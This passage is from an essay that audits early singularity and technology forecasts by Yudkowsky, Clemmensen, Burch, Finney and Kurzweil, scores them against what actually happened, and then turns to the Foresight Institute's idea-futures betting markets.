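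The second step is the weakest. In September 1996 Clemmensen told Robin Hanson that people understand computers well enough to design better ones, so an entity that was partly a computer could do the same and would improve rapidly. Hanson answered in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, to which Brin and colleagues contributed. He pointed out that computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades without speeding up progress in chips, because the design work had become harder at the same time, as people usually make the easiest improvements first.

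By July 1998 Clemmensen was describing the starting point as a human programmer joined to a set of software development tools. He also relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. He wrote that another twenty years of it would multiply several measures of computer capability by a million. That would require doubling every year, since doubling every two years gives a factor of only about a thousand.

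In *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, Clemmensen (2001) still expected the singularity by 2006, though he added that he had once told Damien Broderick to disregard any prediction made more than a year ahead. In January 2002 he called the date "arbitrary" but stood by it. As far as he could tell, everyone else who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier, so the forecasts were getting closer to his.

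He was wrong that the forecasters had all moved their dates earlier, since both Moravec and I. J. Good had moved theirs later. Even if everyone had moved earlier, that would have been weak evidence, because these people read one another's posts and could all have become more optimistic without any progress in AI.

Clemmensen also had an explanation for the lack of visible signs. If change is exponential, most people will notice nothing until shortly before the singularity. If the singularity depends on a single breakthrough, a small group could achieve it without warning. In either case, the world of 2002 would look much the same whether the singularity was four or forty years away, so his reasoning gave him no way to discover his mistake before 2006.

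### Extrapolating the forecasts

Yudkowsky had already turned the movement of other people's forecasts into a calculation. In October 1997 Yudkowsky gave 2008 as the most probable year, using what he called his "oddest calculating method yet":

- Between 1980 and 1995, he believed, the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier for every year that passed.
- In 1995 the singularity was therefore 25 years away. Each further year would bring the date a year nearer and also move it a year earlier, so the wait would shrink by two years annually.
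- A wait of 25 years that shrinks by two years annually runs out after 12.5 years, in the middle of 2007, which he rounded to 2008.

He was half joking, and said he might find the argument compelling only "because it sounds so meta". But he thought the event could happen any day. He wrote that, for all anyone knew at the time, it might have happened when Douglas Lenat first ran Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb.

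Hal Finney replied that in his experience the singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years away, and asked who had predicted 2035 in 1980. Yudkowsky answered from memory that Moravec had, in 1980 or perhaps 1984. Finney pointed out that Moravec's *Mind Children* came out in 1988 and gave 2010 and 2030 as its hardware dates. The calculation therefore rested on a starting point that Yudkowsky couldn't document. The same method applied to Moravec's own dates implies that humanlike machines would never arrive, because he put them forty years away in both 1988 and 1998.

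Finney's best example came from G. Harry Stine, who in 1961 extrapolated the speed at which people could travel and found that it would become infinite in 1982. Finney was right to doubt the 2008 date, but wrong to doubt that computers would keep doubling in performance for the price every two years over the next decade.

In the same post, Yudkowsky also gave odds of 2 to 1 that either a singularity or the death of the world would follow within two years of "Big Money" starting to pour into singularity development. In January 2023 Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, a company that openly aims to build AI that outperforms people. Neither event had happened by January 2025. Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of about 67%, so the forecast's Brier score is about 0.44, worse than the 0.25 he would have earned by saying 50%.

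### The Plan to Singularity

On the first day of 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the list, with a target date of 2010 if work started soon. He had worked out the plan backwards, starting from a finished seed AI that he called Elisson. Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he wanted a whole industry to do most of the work:

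1. Programmers create Flare, a new programming language. It stores programs and their data in XML, a labelled text format that is easy to extend, so that people and AI programs can attach notes to any part of a program.
2. Volunteers build Aicore, a free framework for AI, at first in the existing language Python. Other programmers add modules that help it to notice, understand and invent things in a particular field, such as cash-flow analysis.
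3. Companies use Aicore to find bugs and make software more cheaply. They then have a reason to improve it, and their copies share what they have learned.
4. The AI becomes able to translate any program into Flare and from Flare into fast machine code. It can then understand and improve its own code.
5. A well-funded team turns the result into Elisson and runs it on a rented supercomputer, where it redesigns itself until it surpasses people.

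Very little of this existed. Yudkowsky had more than half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware", meaning that he was advertising software nobody had written. He thought the project could start with about $100,000, provided $300,000 was available to keep it going for three years. He thought his proposed institute should definitely reach the singularity if it had between $100 million and $1 billion.

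His confidence came partly from Eurisko, which had done well at a war game and at chip design. He considered it the only serious attempt so far to build a whole mind, and was encouraged that there was "no long history of failure to contend with". This reasoning left out forty years of disappointing AI research. Lenat, who created Eurisko, was less encouraged. He decided that such programs ran out of ideas without a large store of common sense, and spent the following decades building one by hand.

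In the 1998 discussion, Max More raised a further problem with the last step. People already have human-level intelligence, and researchers who study the mind have not used it to make themselves much smarter. He saw no reason why an AI at the same level should do better, apart from thinking faster. Yudkowsky answered that Elisson would come with an explanation of its own design, which no brain does. This would be a real advantage, but it doesn't show how quickly the improvements would come.

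### Why the target was 2010

The plan also contains a forecast for AI, which is ten years later than the target. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and neither of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at 2010, AI at 2020 and uploads at 2040. The target for AI therefore came from his forecast for nanotechnology. He chose AI because he thought extra money and effort could bring it forward by ten years but could not bring uploads forward by thirty.

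Yudkowsky believed he had to create a superhuman AI before anyone had nanotechnological weapons. He called this a "quick kill" by AI and considered it humanity's main hope. In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. Someone might release self-copying machines that consumed the Earth, a disaster known as "grey goo", or the mere prospect of nanotechnology might provoke a nuclear war.

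Nanotechnology would also supply enormous computing power, but he thought the power would come too late to help. The existing seed AIs would be too simple to use it. New ones designed for unlimited computing power would need months of debugging, and somebody would destroy the world in the meantime. *The Plan to Singularity* therefore includes precautions in case nanotechnology came first, such as building survival stations in space and designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance. This AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by using molecular computers to search through far more possibilities.

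Nobody has built such weapons, so the deadline was wrong. In the plan, he gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible.

### Two technologies that would build each other

Others in the movement also linked AI to nanotechnology, usually with less dread. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that assemblers could build brain-like hardware about a million times faster than a brain, and that AI would speed up the design of molecular machines. His 1993 forecast of a million supercomputers in a pocket also implied far more computing power for AI. Clemmensen thought that if an assembler set off the singularity, it would do so by first making a huge amount of computing power, as in his example of a desktop supercomputer factory.

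Bostrom explained the link most carefully in his comment for the 1998 discussion. He argued that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and that nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain. The software would probably follow fairly soon, perhaps within a few years. He thought programmers would create it using methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection. If the software proved very hard to write, uploads might come first.

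Bostrom also considered what would happen if only one of the two technologies arrived. With nanotechnology alone, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because designing complex machines would still be a huge job for human engineers. With superintelligence alone, he thought there might still be a singularity, though nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within a few days.

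This link helps explain the early dates. If each technology soon leads to the other, the singularity follows whichever arrives first. Someone who gave each an even chance by 2010, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of getting at least one at 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. But the forecasts were not independent, because the same people made both and based both on the belief that technology in general was accelerating. If that belief was wrong, both dates would be too early, and the link would make the predicted date of the singularity earlier still.

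### How 2035 became 2008

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the list, told Yudkowsky that he remembered Yudkowsky's forecast for the singularity moving from 2035 to 2025, and then to 2008. Yudkowsky advised him not to count on a singularity to free him from his mortgage, because the range of possible dates still went up to 2020. But he thought 2025 was now "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date, and gave several reasons for the change.

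Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a singularity before 2010 mainly because he no longer thought the project needed the whole human race. He wrote that he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cheap supercomputer made of linked PCs. This also made much of his *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete. After he helped found the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note to the plan saying that a private team might build the AI in three stages, without an AI industry. He had still not built anything that could show whether the design would work.

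He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude because neurons are so slow, an argument he repeated twenty years later in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote that even a spreadsheet would need massively parallel hardware if it ran on 200-hertz processors. He did not give his starting figure, but cutting Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second by that much leaves 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹, which ten to a hundred good PCs could have supplied in 2001.

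The point about slow neurons is sound, but the size of the cut was a guess, because nobody knew how much of the brain's parallel activity merely compensates for slow neurons and how much the work itself requires.

His third reason was that nanotechnology, and to a lesser extent cognitive science and commercial AI, had moved faster than he expected.

The last reason was that he began asking a different question. He used to ask how absurd it was to imagine that he would ever collect a pension. Now he asked how soon he needed to do something to get it done before the singularity. Answering that requires a date that is early but still plausible, so part of the move from 2025 to 2008 may have come from the new question rather than a change of belief.

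Fehlinger also remembered the sequence as simpler than it was. Yudkowsky had already predicted 2008 in 1997, by extrapolating other people's forecasts. In January 1999 he wrote that everything should be over "one way or the other" by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest. By 2001 he had returned to 2008 for entirely different reasons. This could be a coincidence, but he may have settled on the year first and found the new reasons afterward.

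### The 2005–2020 range

People soon misremembered these dates. In *When Singularity?*, Smigrodzki (2002) said he had thought the 2006 prediction was Yudkowsky's, and recalled Yudkowsky's range a year earlier as 2008 to 2025. Yudkowsky didn't remember giving that range but took Smigrodzki's word for it, although his own January 2001 post had called 2025 ridiculous. He said his current range was 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely.

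He later explained that he had made the wider range by taking his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moving the ends outward until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside them. That added three years at the beginning and five at the end, which is very little for an event that depended on inventions nobody had made.

Kelly later collected predicted dates for the singularity in *The Maes-Garreau Point* to see whether people tend to expect it within their own lifetimes. He listed Yudkowsky under 2005, which was the lower end of Yudkowsky's range and not his best guess.

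| Forecaster and year | Date | What it was | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen, 1996 | 2006 | Latest date | Missed by at least 20 years |
| Yudkowsky, 1997 | 2008 | Most probable year | Missed by at least 18 years |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2025, or 2040 at the latest | Singularity or extinction | 2025 missed by at least 1 year; 2040 open |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Not met |
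| Yudkowsky, 2000 | 2020 | AI at the current pace | Missed by at least 6 years |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | 2008, or up to 2020 | Expected date and upper limit | Both missed, the limit by at least 6 years |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2005 to 2020 | Range | Missed by at least 6 years |

Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast held up best because it had the widest range. Over the next two years he moved its upper limit from 2040 to 2020, which made the forecast worse.

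Yudkowsky has since disowned all of this. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", and elsewhere he has asked people to treat his writing from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The website also mentions a book due out in late 2006, so he had probably changed his mind before 2008. That counts in his favour, but the forecasts still belong in the record, and Garfinkel later used them to argue against deferring too much to Yudkowsky's views on AI.

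### The route AI took instead

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that building a seed AI was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". But the phrase he rejected describes fairly well how companies built the AI of the 2020s. They trained large neural networks on huge collections of text, using far more computing power than anyone had used before. This took a great deal of skilled engineering, but nobody wrote the parts of a mind one by one.

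The hardware was conventional too, first graphics chips and then similar chips designed for AI, none of them built by assemblers. Clemmensen and Yudkowsky were right that AI didn't have to wait for molecular computers, but they greatly underestimated how much ordinary computing it would need. A hundred good PCs from 2001 could do about 10¹¹ calculations a second. At that speed, training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would have taken nearly 100,000 years.

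A neural network also differs from a seed AI in how it can improve itself. Elisson was supposed to read its own source code, understand why each part was there and write something better. A modern language model's abilities are mostly in billions of learned numbers, which neither the model nor its developers can read like source code. AI programs do help write the software that trains later models, which is a kind of self-improvement, but people still direct the work, and each new model needs its own long and expensive training.

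Yudkowsky was right about several smaller things. He argued that source code was a natural subject for AI, and that AI should be sold as an assistant for programmers. Helping programmers became one of AI's main commercial uses. He also wanted "scalable" software, which would keep improving as people gave it more computing power and so sustain demand for faster chips. Neural networks turned out to do this. But he had planned to use Python only until Flare was ready, and Python became the main language of AI research, while nobody built a major AI system in Flare.

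His emergency plan, a brute-force seed AI, came closer to what happened than his main plan. It was supposed to substitute computing power for clever design, as Deep Blue had done in chess, though he thought it would need molecular computers. Clemmensen's idea of a programmer with powerful tools also looks more familiar in 2026 than it did in 1996, but those tools came out of AI research, which he had expected to be the slower route.

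Bostrom's view of the software has held up better than either man's. He thought neural networks were one of the likely methods, and that classical AI, in which programmers write the rules of reasoning by hand, was less likely to succeed. He also expected superintelligence and nanotechnology each to help bring about the other. Both predictions remain untested, although AI already helps to design proteins.

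## How did their forecasts of everyday technology turn out?

Their forecasts of ordinary computer hardware were good, but most of the others came true late or still haven't. Greg Burch and Ray Kurzweil each listed dates for more than a hundred smaller changes, from faster PCs to longer lives. Nearly all of those dates have passed, so the lists are better evidence of a forecaster's judgement than a single date for the singularity.

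### Burch's lists for 2000, 2005 and 2015

On 8 May 1998 Burch asked the Extropians list for specific predictions under fifteen headings, from computers to law and art, in five-year steps up to 2020. Burch posted the first lists the next day, for 2000 and 2005, covering only rich countries, and added a looser scenario for 2005 to 2015 on 17 May. In the table, "late" means a prediction came true after Burch's date, and "not yet" means it had not come true by December 2026.

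| What Burch expected | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs at 600 MHz | 2000 | Typical; the fastest reached 1 GHz in March 2000 | Right |
| Flat screens everywhere | 2005 | Overtook tube monitors in about 2003–2004 | Right |
| Consumer virtual reality everywhere | 2005 | Good headsets from 2016, still a minority product | Not yet |
| Videophones everywhere | 2005 | Video calls became routine in the 2010s | Late |
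| Electronic commerce the largest part of the consumer economy | 2005 | 2–3% of US retail sales in 2005, about 16% in 2025 | Not yet |
| Alzheimer's disease cured | 2005 | Drugs that slow it slightly, from 2023 | Not yet |
| AIDS eradicated | 2005 | About 40 million people had HIV in 2024 | Not yet |
| First commercial fusion plants under construction | 2005 | Helion started one in Washington state in 2025 | Late |
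| Arrays of scanning tunnelling microscopes common in manufacturing | 2005 | Still a laboratory technique | Not yet |
| Hybrid cars common | 2005 | About 1% of US sales in 2005, about 10% in 2024 | Late |
| Private spacecraft carrying people into orbit | 2005 | SpaceX did this in 2020 | Late |
| International Space Station privatised | 2005 | Governments still run it | Not yet |
| Virtual courtrooms common | 2005 | Common in 2020, because of the pandemic | Late |
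| Smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) common | 2005 | On the Ethereum network from 2015, mostly for cryptocurrency | Late |
| AI agents important in the economy, with the legal standing of human agents | About 2015 | Important by the mid-2020s, without the legal standing | Half late, half not yet |

Two of the fifteen forecasts were right, six were late, six haven't happened and one has a split result. Burch also made much safer forecasts, such as continuing political battles over abortion and drugs, so a different fifteen could give him a better score. Counting the fusion forecast as late is generous, because Helion started building before any fusion machine had produced more electricity than it used.

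The predictions that came true late often took about three times as long as he expected. In 1998 he thought that within seven years private companies would carry people into orbit and courts would routinely hold hearings by video. Both took 22 years. Video links had been good enough for courts for years before the pandemic forced judges to use them.

Computer speed was the easiest thing to forecast because it followed a steady trend. Paul Hughes also forecast 600 MHz for 2000. Dan Clemmensen expected 1 GHz in an expensive home machine, and chips of that speed went on sale in March 2000. For 2005, Burch expected 1 to 2 GHz, but an ordinary new desktop ran at about 3 GHz. He also expected solid-state storage to be replacing 50-gigabyte hard disks by then. Hard disks were already bigger than that, and solid-state drives replaced them in ordinary laptops only in the late 2010s.

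His medical forecasts were his least accurate. He expected doctors to cure Alzheimer's and eradicate AIDS, and also to have perfected nerve regeneration by 2005 and nearly eradicated coronary artery disease, which is still the world's leading cause of death.

One of Burch's medical forecasts probably came from a news story. On 3 May 1998 The New York Times ran a front-page story about drugs that starve tumours of their blood supply. Six days later Burch predicted that two such drugs, angiostatin and endostatin, would prove highly effective against cancer in their first human trials. The trials were disappointing. Science writers remember the story as notorious hype, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), and Kurzweil also cited it in his 1999 book. Dan Fabulich, who replied to Burch within hours, had expected the drugs to work "nowhere near as well as they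 did for mice". He also thought that no treatment for Alzheimer's would be close to a cure in 2000. For 2005 he expected a human clone but still no assembler.

Before writing his third list, Burch reviewed the replies and noticed that people who worked with computers were far less optimistic than he was about medicine and space. He thought this was because he knew more. He followed the space industry closely, knew of an "astonishing number" of serious private launch companies, and expected impressive progress in orbit and beyond before 2010. By the end of 2010, SpaceX had flown a few rockets and one empty capsule, and no company had landed anything on the Moon. The people who worked with computers had been more accurate, despite having less information. They were also right to be somewhat more optimistic than Burch about computer speed.

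The 2005–2015 scenario is mostly about virtual reality. Burch thought many people would stop buying luxuries because $100 would get them 80% of the experience of a $250,000 Lamborghini in virtual reality. He expected energy use and birth rates in rich countries to start falling as a result. Energy use in rich countries did level off after about 2007, and birth rates fell in many of them, but virtual reality was not the cause. He also expected gene therapies for most diseases, but doctors have them for only a small number. His best forecasts were that full assemblers would not arrive by 2015 and that uploads would still be relatively remote.

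### Finney's safer bet

In April 1999 Burch told the list that he was still "pretty happy" with the timeline. Finney asked whether each item for 2000 was likely even by the end of 2003, which gave Burch three extra years, and disagreed with about 90% of them. Some of the items were already milder than the originals. In 1998 Burch had expected micromachines, tiny mechanical parts made like computer chips, to be ubiquitous in major consumer devices. By 1999 he expected only that they would be available in some.

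| Burch's item for about 2000 | Finney's answer | By the end of 2003 | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat screens common | No, too expensive | Common | Burch |
| Practical consumer virtual reality | No | None | Finney |
| Programs that search the web full-time for one user | No, too inefficient | Google Alerts, from August 2003 | Burch |
| Cars with built-in phone links | No | On sale since 1996 | Burch |
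| Practical consumer videophones | No | Video chat on PCs, with few users | Finney |
| Alzheimer's breakthrough | No reason to expect it | None | Finney |
| Endostatin highly effective | Probably not | Disappointing trials | Finney |
| Medicines from farm animals common | Doubtful | None on the market | Finney |
| Small gas turbines for homes | "No chance" | Sold mainly to businesses | Finney |
| Microscope arrays that build diamond | "No way" | None | Finney |
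| Micromachines in major consumer devices | Only in airbags | Also in inkjet printers and projectors | Burch |
| Competitive hybrid cars | Only with subsidies | On sale, with tax breaks | Unclear |
| Practical private electronic cash | Very doubtful | Some private currencies, no digital banknotes | Unclear |
| Virtual courtrooms demonstrated | Unlikely | Courts already held some hearings by video | Burch |
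| Complete overhaul of the US tax code | "Absolutely not" | No | Finney |

Finney beats Burch eight to five, with two unclear. He had pointed out in advance that "no" is the safer bet when other people are looking for breakthroughs, and he admitted that he also had the advantage of writing a year after Burch.

All five of his mistakes were about electronics or communication, and most concerned things that somebody was already selling or using. "No" was right for every item that required a medical discovery, a new manufacturing method or an act of Congress. So his rule works well for inventions and poorly for products that only need to become cheaper.

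Finney was also too pessimistic about two items outside the table. He wrote that small private aircraft were "dead" as a business, but Cirrus began delivering a successful light plane made of composite materials that same year. He thought a stock market crash would end the trend towards private investment for retirement. The market crashed in 2000, but American employers kept moving workers from company pensions to individual investment accounts.

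Burch was "flat-out amazed" by Finney's reply and answered it point by point. His best answers drew on products that already existed. He had used a friend's head-mounted display as a computer monitor without feeling sick, he knew lawyers who dictated most of their drafts to a computer, and plenty of cars already had phone links. He also predicted that a 17-inch flat screen would cost $400 to $500 by 2003, which was about right. But dictation software did not make speech input common by 2003, and head-mounted displays did not lead to a market for virtual reality.

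Burch's weaker answers relied on demand. He expected progress on Alzheimer's because the baby boomers were ageing, and medicines from farm animals because there was "way too much money" in them for it not to happen. He cited the Dutch company Pharming, whose first cows engineered to produce a drug in their milk had just been born. Money can speed up research, but it doesn't guarantee that a treatment will work or that raising cows will be the cheapest way to make a drug. Burch would also have lost the fairly large bet he said he would make on endostatin.

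Burch backed down on several predictions. He had become less sure about drugs for coronary artery disease, and he called the human clone and Boeing's high-speed airliner "throw-away" predictions. Both men seem to have overlooked statins when they discussed heart drugs. In a 1994 trial, one statin cut coronary deaths among heart patients by about 40%, so the prediction of "very effective" treatments had arguably come true before Burch wrote it.

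Burch told Finney to ask Nick Szabo, who had developed the idea of smart contracts, about those contracts and private electronic cash. Burch now thought the contracts might not appear until about 2010, a much better date than his original one. The electronic cash did not arrive until January 2009, when Bitcoin started. Finney, who had called the idea very doubtful, received the first Bitcoin payment from its anonymous inventor.

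Two forecasts that Burch made in passing did better than most of his list. He bet on George W. Bush to win the presidency, and he expected a big stock market correction within six months of 1 January 2000. The Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March and lost more than a third of its value by late May.

Burch thought their underlying disagreement was about "social friction", and whether people were accepting new technology faster than before. Finney thought society had too much inertia for technology to change it significantly by the end of 2003. The courtrooms and the slow growth of online shopping support Finney. But mobile phones and the web spread quickly, so friction varies by product. Finney also expected developments that neither of them had foreseen. Napster, a program for sharing music files, appeared two months later and soon had tens of millions of users.

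People outside the Extropian movement shared this kind of optimism. In May 1998 Finney picked out nine medical advances that British Telecom's resident futurist expected by 2000, including artificial blood and an artificial pancreas. Finney said he would be surprised if more than one or two arrived on time. US regulators approved the first partly automatic artificial pancreas in 2016.

### A timeline without definitions

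Burch then tried to collect forecasts more systematically. In *EXTRO4*, Burch (1999) announced "Timeline to 2020", a project he ran with Billy and Jocelyn Brown and other Texas Extropians. They wanted comments from the whole movement before a conference that August. The website had eight broad areas with a page for each development, and Burch asked people to say when each would become possible, available, common and ubiquitous. These four levels were an improvement because they would have distinguished when the first good virtual reality headset appeared from when every household had one.

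Finney liked the project but complained that many of its hundred or so topics had no definitions. He asked whether "Expectation of Immortality" meant the date when he expected immortality to arrive or the date when most people would come to expect it someday. The form also had no option for "after 2020", so participants could not answer that something would happen later or never. A survey like this will produce early dates even if half the participants are sceptics.

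Finney thought a few topics, including "AI (Human-Equivalent)", were already clear enough. That topic now looks like one of those most in need of a definition, since Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 can be right or wrong depending on which test of human-level AI a judge uses.

Burch agreed about the definitions and said the team had run out of time. He suggested that visitors write the missing ones in their comments.

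### Two audits of Kurzweil

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* has chapters describing life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the most thorough independent checks of both. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the 2009 text into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine people took part, though only one marked every statement. A separate group, who volunteered through the website Youtopia, gave harsher marks.

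Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 assessors, 24 of whom marked every statement. In his instructions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to judge only accuracy and to ignore how trivial or specific a statement was, as well as the effects of COVID-19, which had just moved most meetings and classes online.

| Who judged | Year | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
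|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | About 24% | About 65% |

The first group counted about as many right forecasts as wrong ones for 2009. The forecasts for 2019 did much worse, with more than half strongly wrong. The assessors unanimously rejected five of them, all about virtual reality or projected images, including one of a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The forecast they rated highest was that an underclass would still exist. The second highest was more impressive. It said that people would use almost unbreakable encryption while databases stored nearly everything they did.

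Neither score is easy to compare with chance. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than guessing, because many of the statements were quite specific, but he admitted that this was only an impression. The statements also depend on one another. Kurzweil assumed that excellent virtual reality would be cheap by 2019, so his forecasts about phone calls, medical examinations and sex all failed when it wasn't. The 105 statements therefore provide much less evidence than 105 independent forecasts would.

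### How the same chapter can score 86% or 42%

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own forecasts for 2009. He judged 115 of 147 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to get an accuracy rate of 86%. People still repeat the figure. Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil's AI vision unfolds* reports a "claimed accuracy rate of over 85 percent" and praises his precision.

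"Essentially correct" meant that the event was only a year or a few years away. Kurzweil argued that he had made his forecasts by decade, and that his critics expected a delay of many decades or thought the event would never happen. In a film he made, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033, and he asked whose vision of the future would then have been right. This is a fair reply to someone who says "never", but he also wrote that most inventions fail because of bad timing and that he studied trends to time his own projects, so the accuracy of his dates matters too. The allowance explains only a small part of the gap, since his score is still 78% without it.

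Most of the gap comes from how he interpreted his own predictions. He had predicted that people would commonly wear computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves, and he cited a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked three-dimensional chips as common, mainly because some makers of image sensors and tiny mechanical devices used stacked layers, though his own essay quotes a forecast that the most advanced kind would reach 6% of the chip market by 2015. For translating telephones, he accepted as sufficient evidence a few apps that had appeared in the second half of 2009.

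In 2005, Kurzweil said computers would "disappear" into clothing and the environment by 2010. John Rennie, who wrote the critique in IEEE Spectrum, argued that if smartphones are enough to make that true, it was already true in 2005, when many people in Kurzweil's audience probably had one in their pockets. This is a good test of such readings, because a forecaster should get no credit for one that was already true when the forecast was made.

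Scores also differ because some judges divide the text more finely than others. In the same book, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in January 2010 and 147 in October, while Armstrong counted 172. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That gives Kurzweil half credit for the forecast, even though the more memorable part was wrong. Another critic marked a sample of his predictions right only if every part held, and put his accuracy at 10 to 20%.

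The volunteers may have been unfair too. Some probably hadn't heard of products that already existed, and a strict reader may reject a vague prediction that a generous one would accept. Armstrong's two groups differed by 12 points, which shows how much depends on who is judging, but the gap between Kurzweil and the more generous group was 44 points. Kurzweil complained, with some justification, that critics picked out a handful of failures and ignored the rest. Armstrong's volunteers considered the whole list, and their figure was still only about half of Kurzweil's.

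### Misses for 2019 that have since come true

Some readers of the audits wondered whether Kurzweil was mostly right but early. If he was ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expected. So far, the predictions about software have been coming true much faster than the rest.

Conversation with machines is the clearest case. Kurzweil expected people to start relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a post on the blog Future and Cosmos, objected that interacting with an on-screen figure still meant something like choosing from five written replies in a video game. Language models now hold open-ended conversations, and millions of people have formed emotional bonds with chatbots. In *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers* (2026),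 a university podcast from the Ryan Institute on Complexity, an MIT Media Lab researcher discusses what a healthy relationship with a chatbot would look like.

Kurzweil also wrote that by 2019 most computing power would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms. That was hard to defend at the time. It is probably true of neural networks in 2026, because AI chips supply so much of the world's computing power, but genetic algorithms remain a minor technique. A commenter on Armstrong's first audit said that live captions and spoken translation, which Kurzweil had expected by 2009, were working well by about 2020. The commenter also thought Kurzweil had been much better at predicting software than hardware or biology.

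Drones are a similar case from the 2009 list. Kurzweil marked his prediction that "warfare is dominated by unmanned intelligent airborne devices" correct because of American drone strikes in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The claim was exaggerated for 2009, but by 2025 drones were causing most casualties in the war in Ukraine, although people still piloted most of the drones.

Kurzweil expected people to prefer remote meetings and classes. These became the norm in 2020, but only because of the pandemic, and the change partly reversed when it eased, with most pupils returning to their classrooms.

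Other failed forecasts still haven't come true. One that forum users mocked in *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019* was that nearly all roads would have reliable automated driving systems. Driverless taxis exist, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks reports that Waymo served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, but that it stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Virtual reality is further behind. Apple's Vision Pro headset works, but indi.ca's *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* reports that forecasts of its sales fell from a million to 150,000.

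Kurzweil expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019. In the US it was 78.9 that year, according to Future and Cosmos, and still about 79 in 2024.

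## Did betting markets do better than individual forecasters?

Betting markets did better than the most outspoken individuals, but not well. In 1999 and 2000, supporters of the Foresight Institute bet real money on when somebody would build two particular nanoscale machines. They rightly gave low odds to the early dates, but put the chance of success by 2020 at roughly two in three, and nobody has succeeded yet. Four of the claims they bet on have now passed their deadlines, and giving each a 50% chance would have scored better than the market prices did.

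### From an article to two markets

In his *Extropy* article on idea futures, Robin Hanson argued that forecasters have bad incentives because they gain by sounding confident or holding popular opinions, and seldom lose anything by being wrong. In a betting market, they would lose money when they were wrong. Traders would buy when they thought a price was too low and sell when they thought it was too high, so the price would settle at something like their joint estimate. People could also answer a bold prediction by asking the forecaster to "put up or shut up".

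In Hanson's scheme, a bank holds the stakes. For $1 it sells a pair of coupons, one worth $1 if the claim comes true and one worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay, so the bank risks nothing. A sceptic can buy a pair and sell the "true" coupon for 30 cents. The sceptic has then spent 70 cents on a coupon that pays $1 if the claim fails. Hanson also wanted the bank to put the stakes in ordinary investments, so that someone betting on an event decades away would earn a return while waiting.

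American law banned public bets of this kind between strangers, so the first large market used play money. Sean Morgan started it as Idea Futures, which was later renamed the Foresight Exchange. The Los Angeles Daily News (1995) reported about 150 claims on the site, on subjects from a cure for AIDS to the O. J. Simpson trial. Players received 50 imaginary dollars a week. Hanson later counted more than 1,500 players and 200 claims.

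Despite its name, the exchange had no connection with the Foresight Institute. On the Extropians list, Linksvayer assumed the institute ran it and was surprised that it had so few claims about nanotechnology. Hal Finney corrected the mistake.

The institute borrowed the exchange's software. Kittlitz's *Status of Idea Futures Project* (1999) reported that the software had been used to run a market at a recent gathering of the institute's Senior Associates, a circle of its supporters. Foresight Institute's *1999 Foresight Gathering* (1999) describes that gathering as a weekend for 200 people in Palo Alto in May. This market used small amounts of real money. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) reports that traders added $1,300 at the next gathering, in May 2000. The organisers put the stakes in a fund that tracked the S&P 500, an index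 of large American companies, much as Hanson had proposed. Only Senior Associates could trade.

### Thirty-two arms and thirty-two adders

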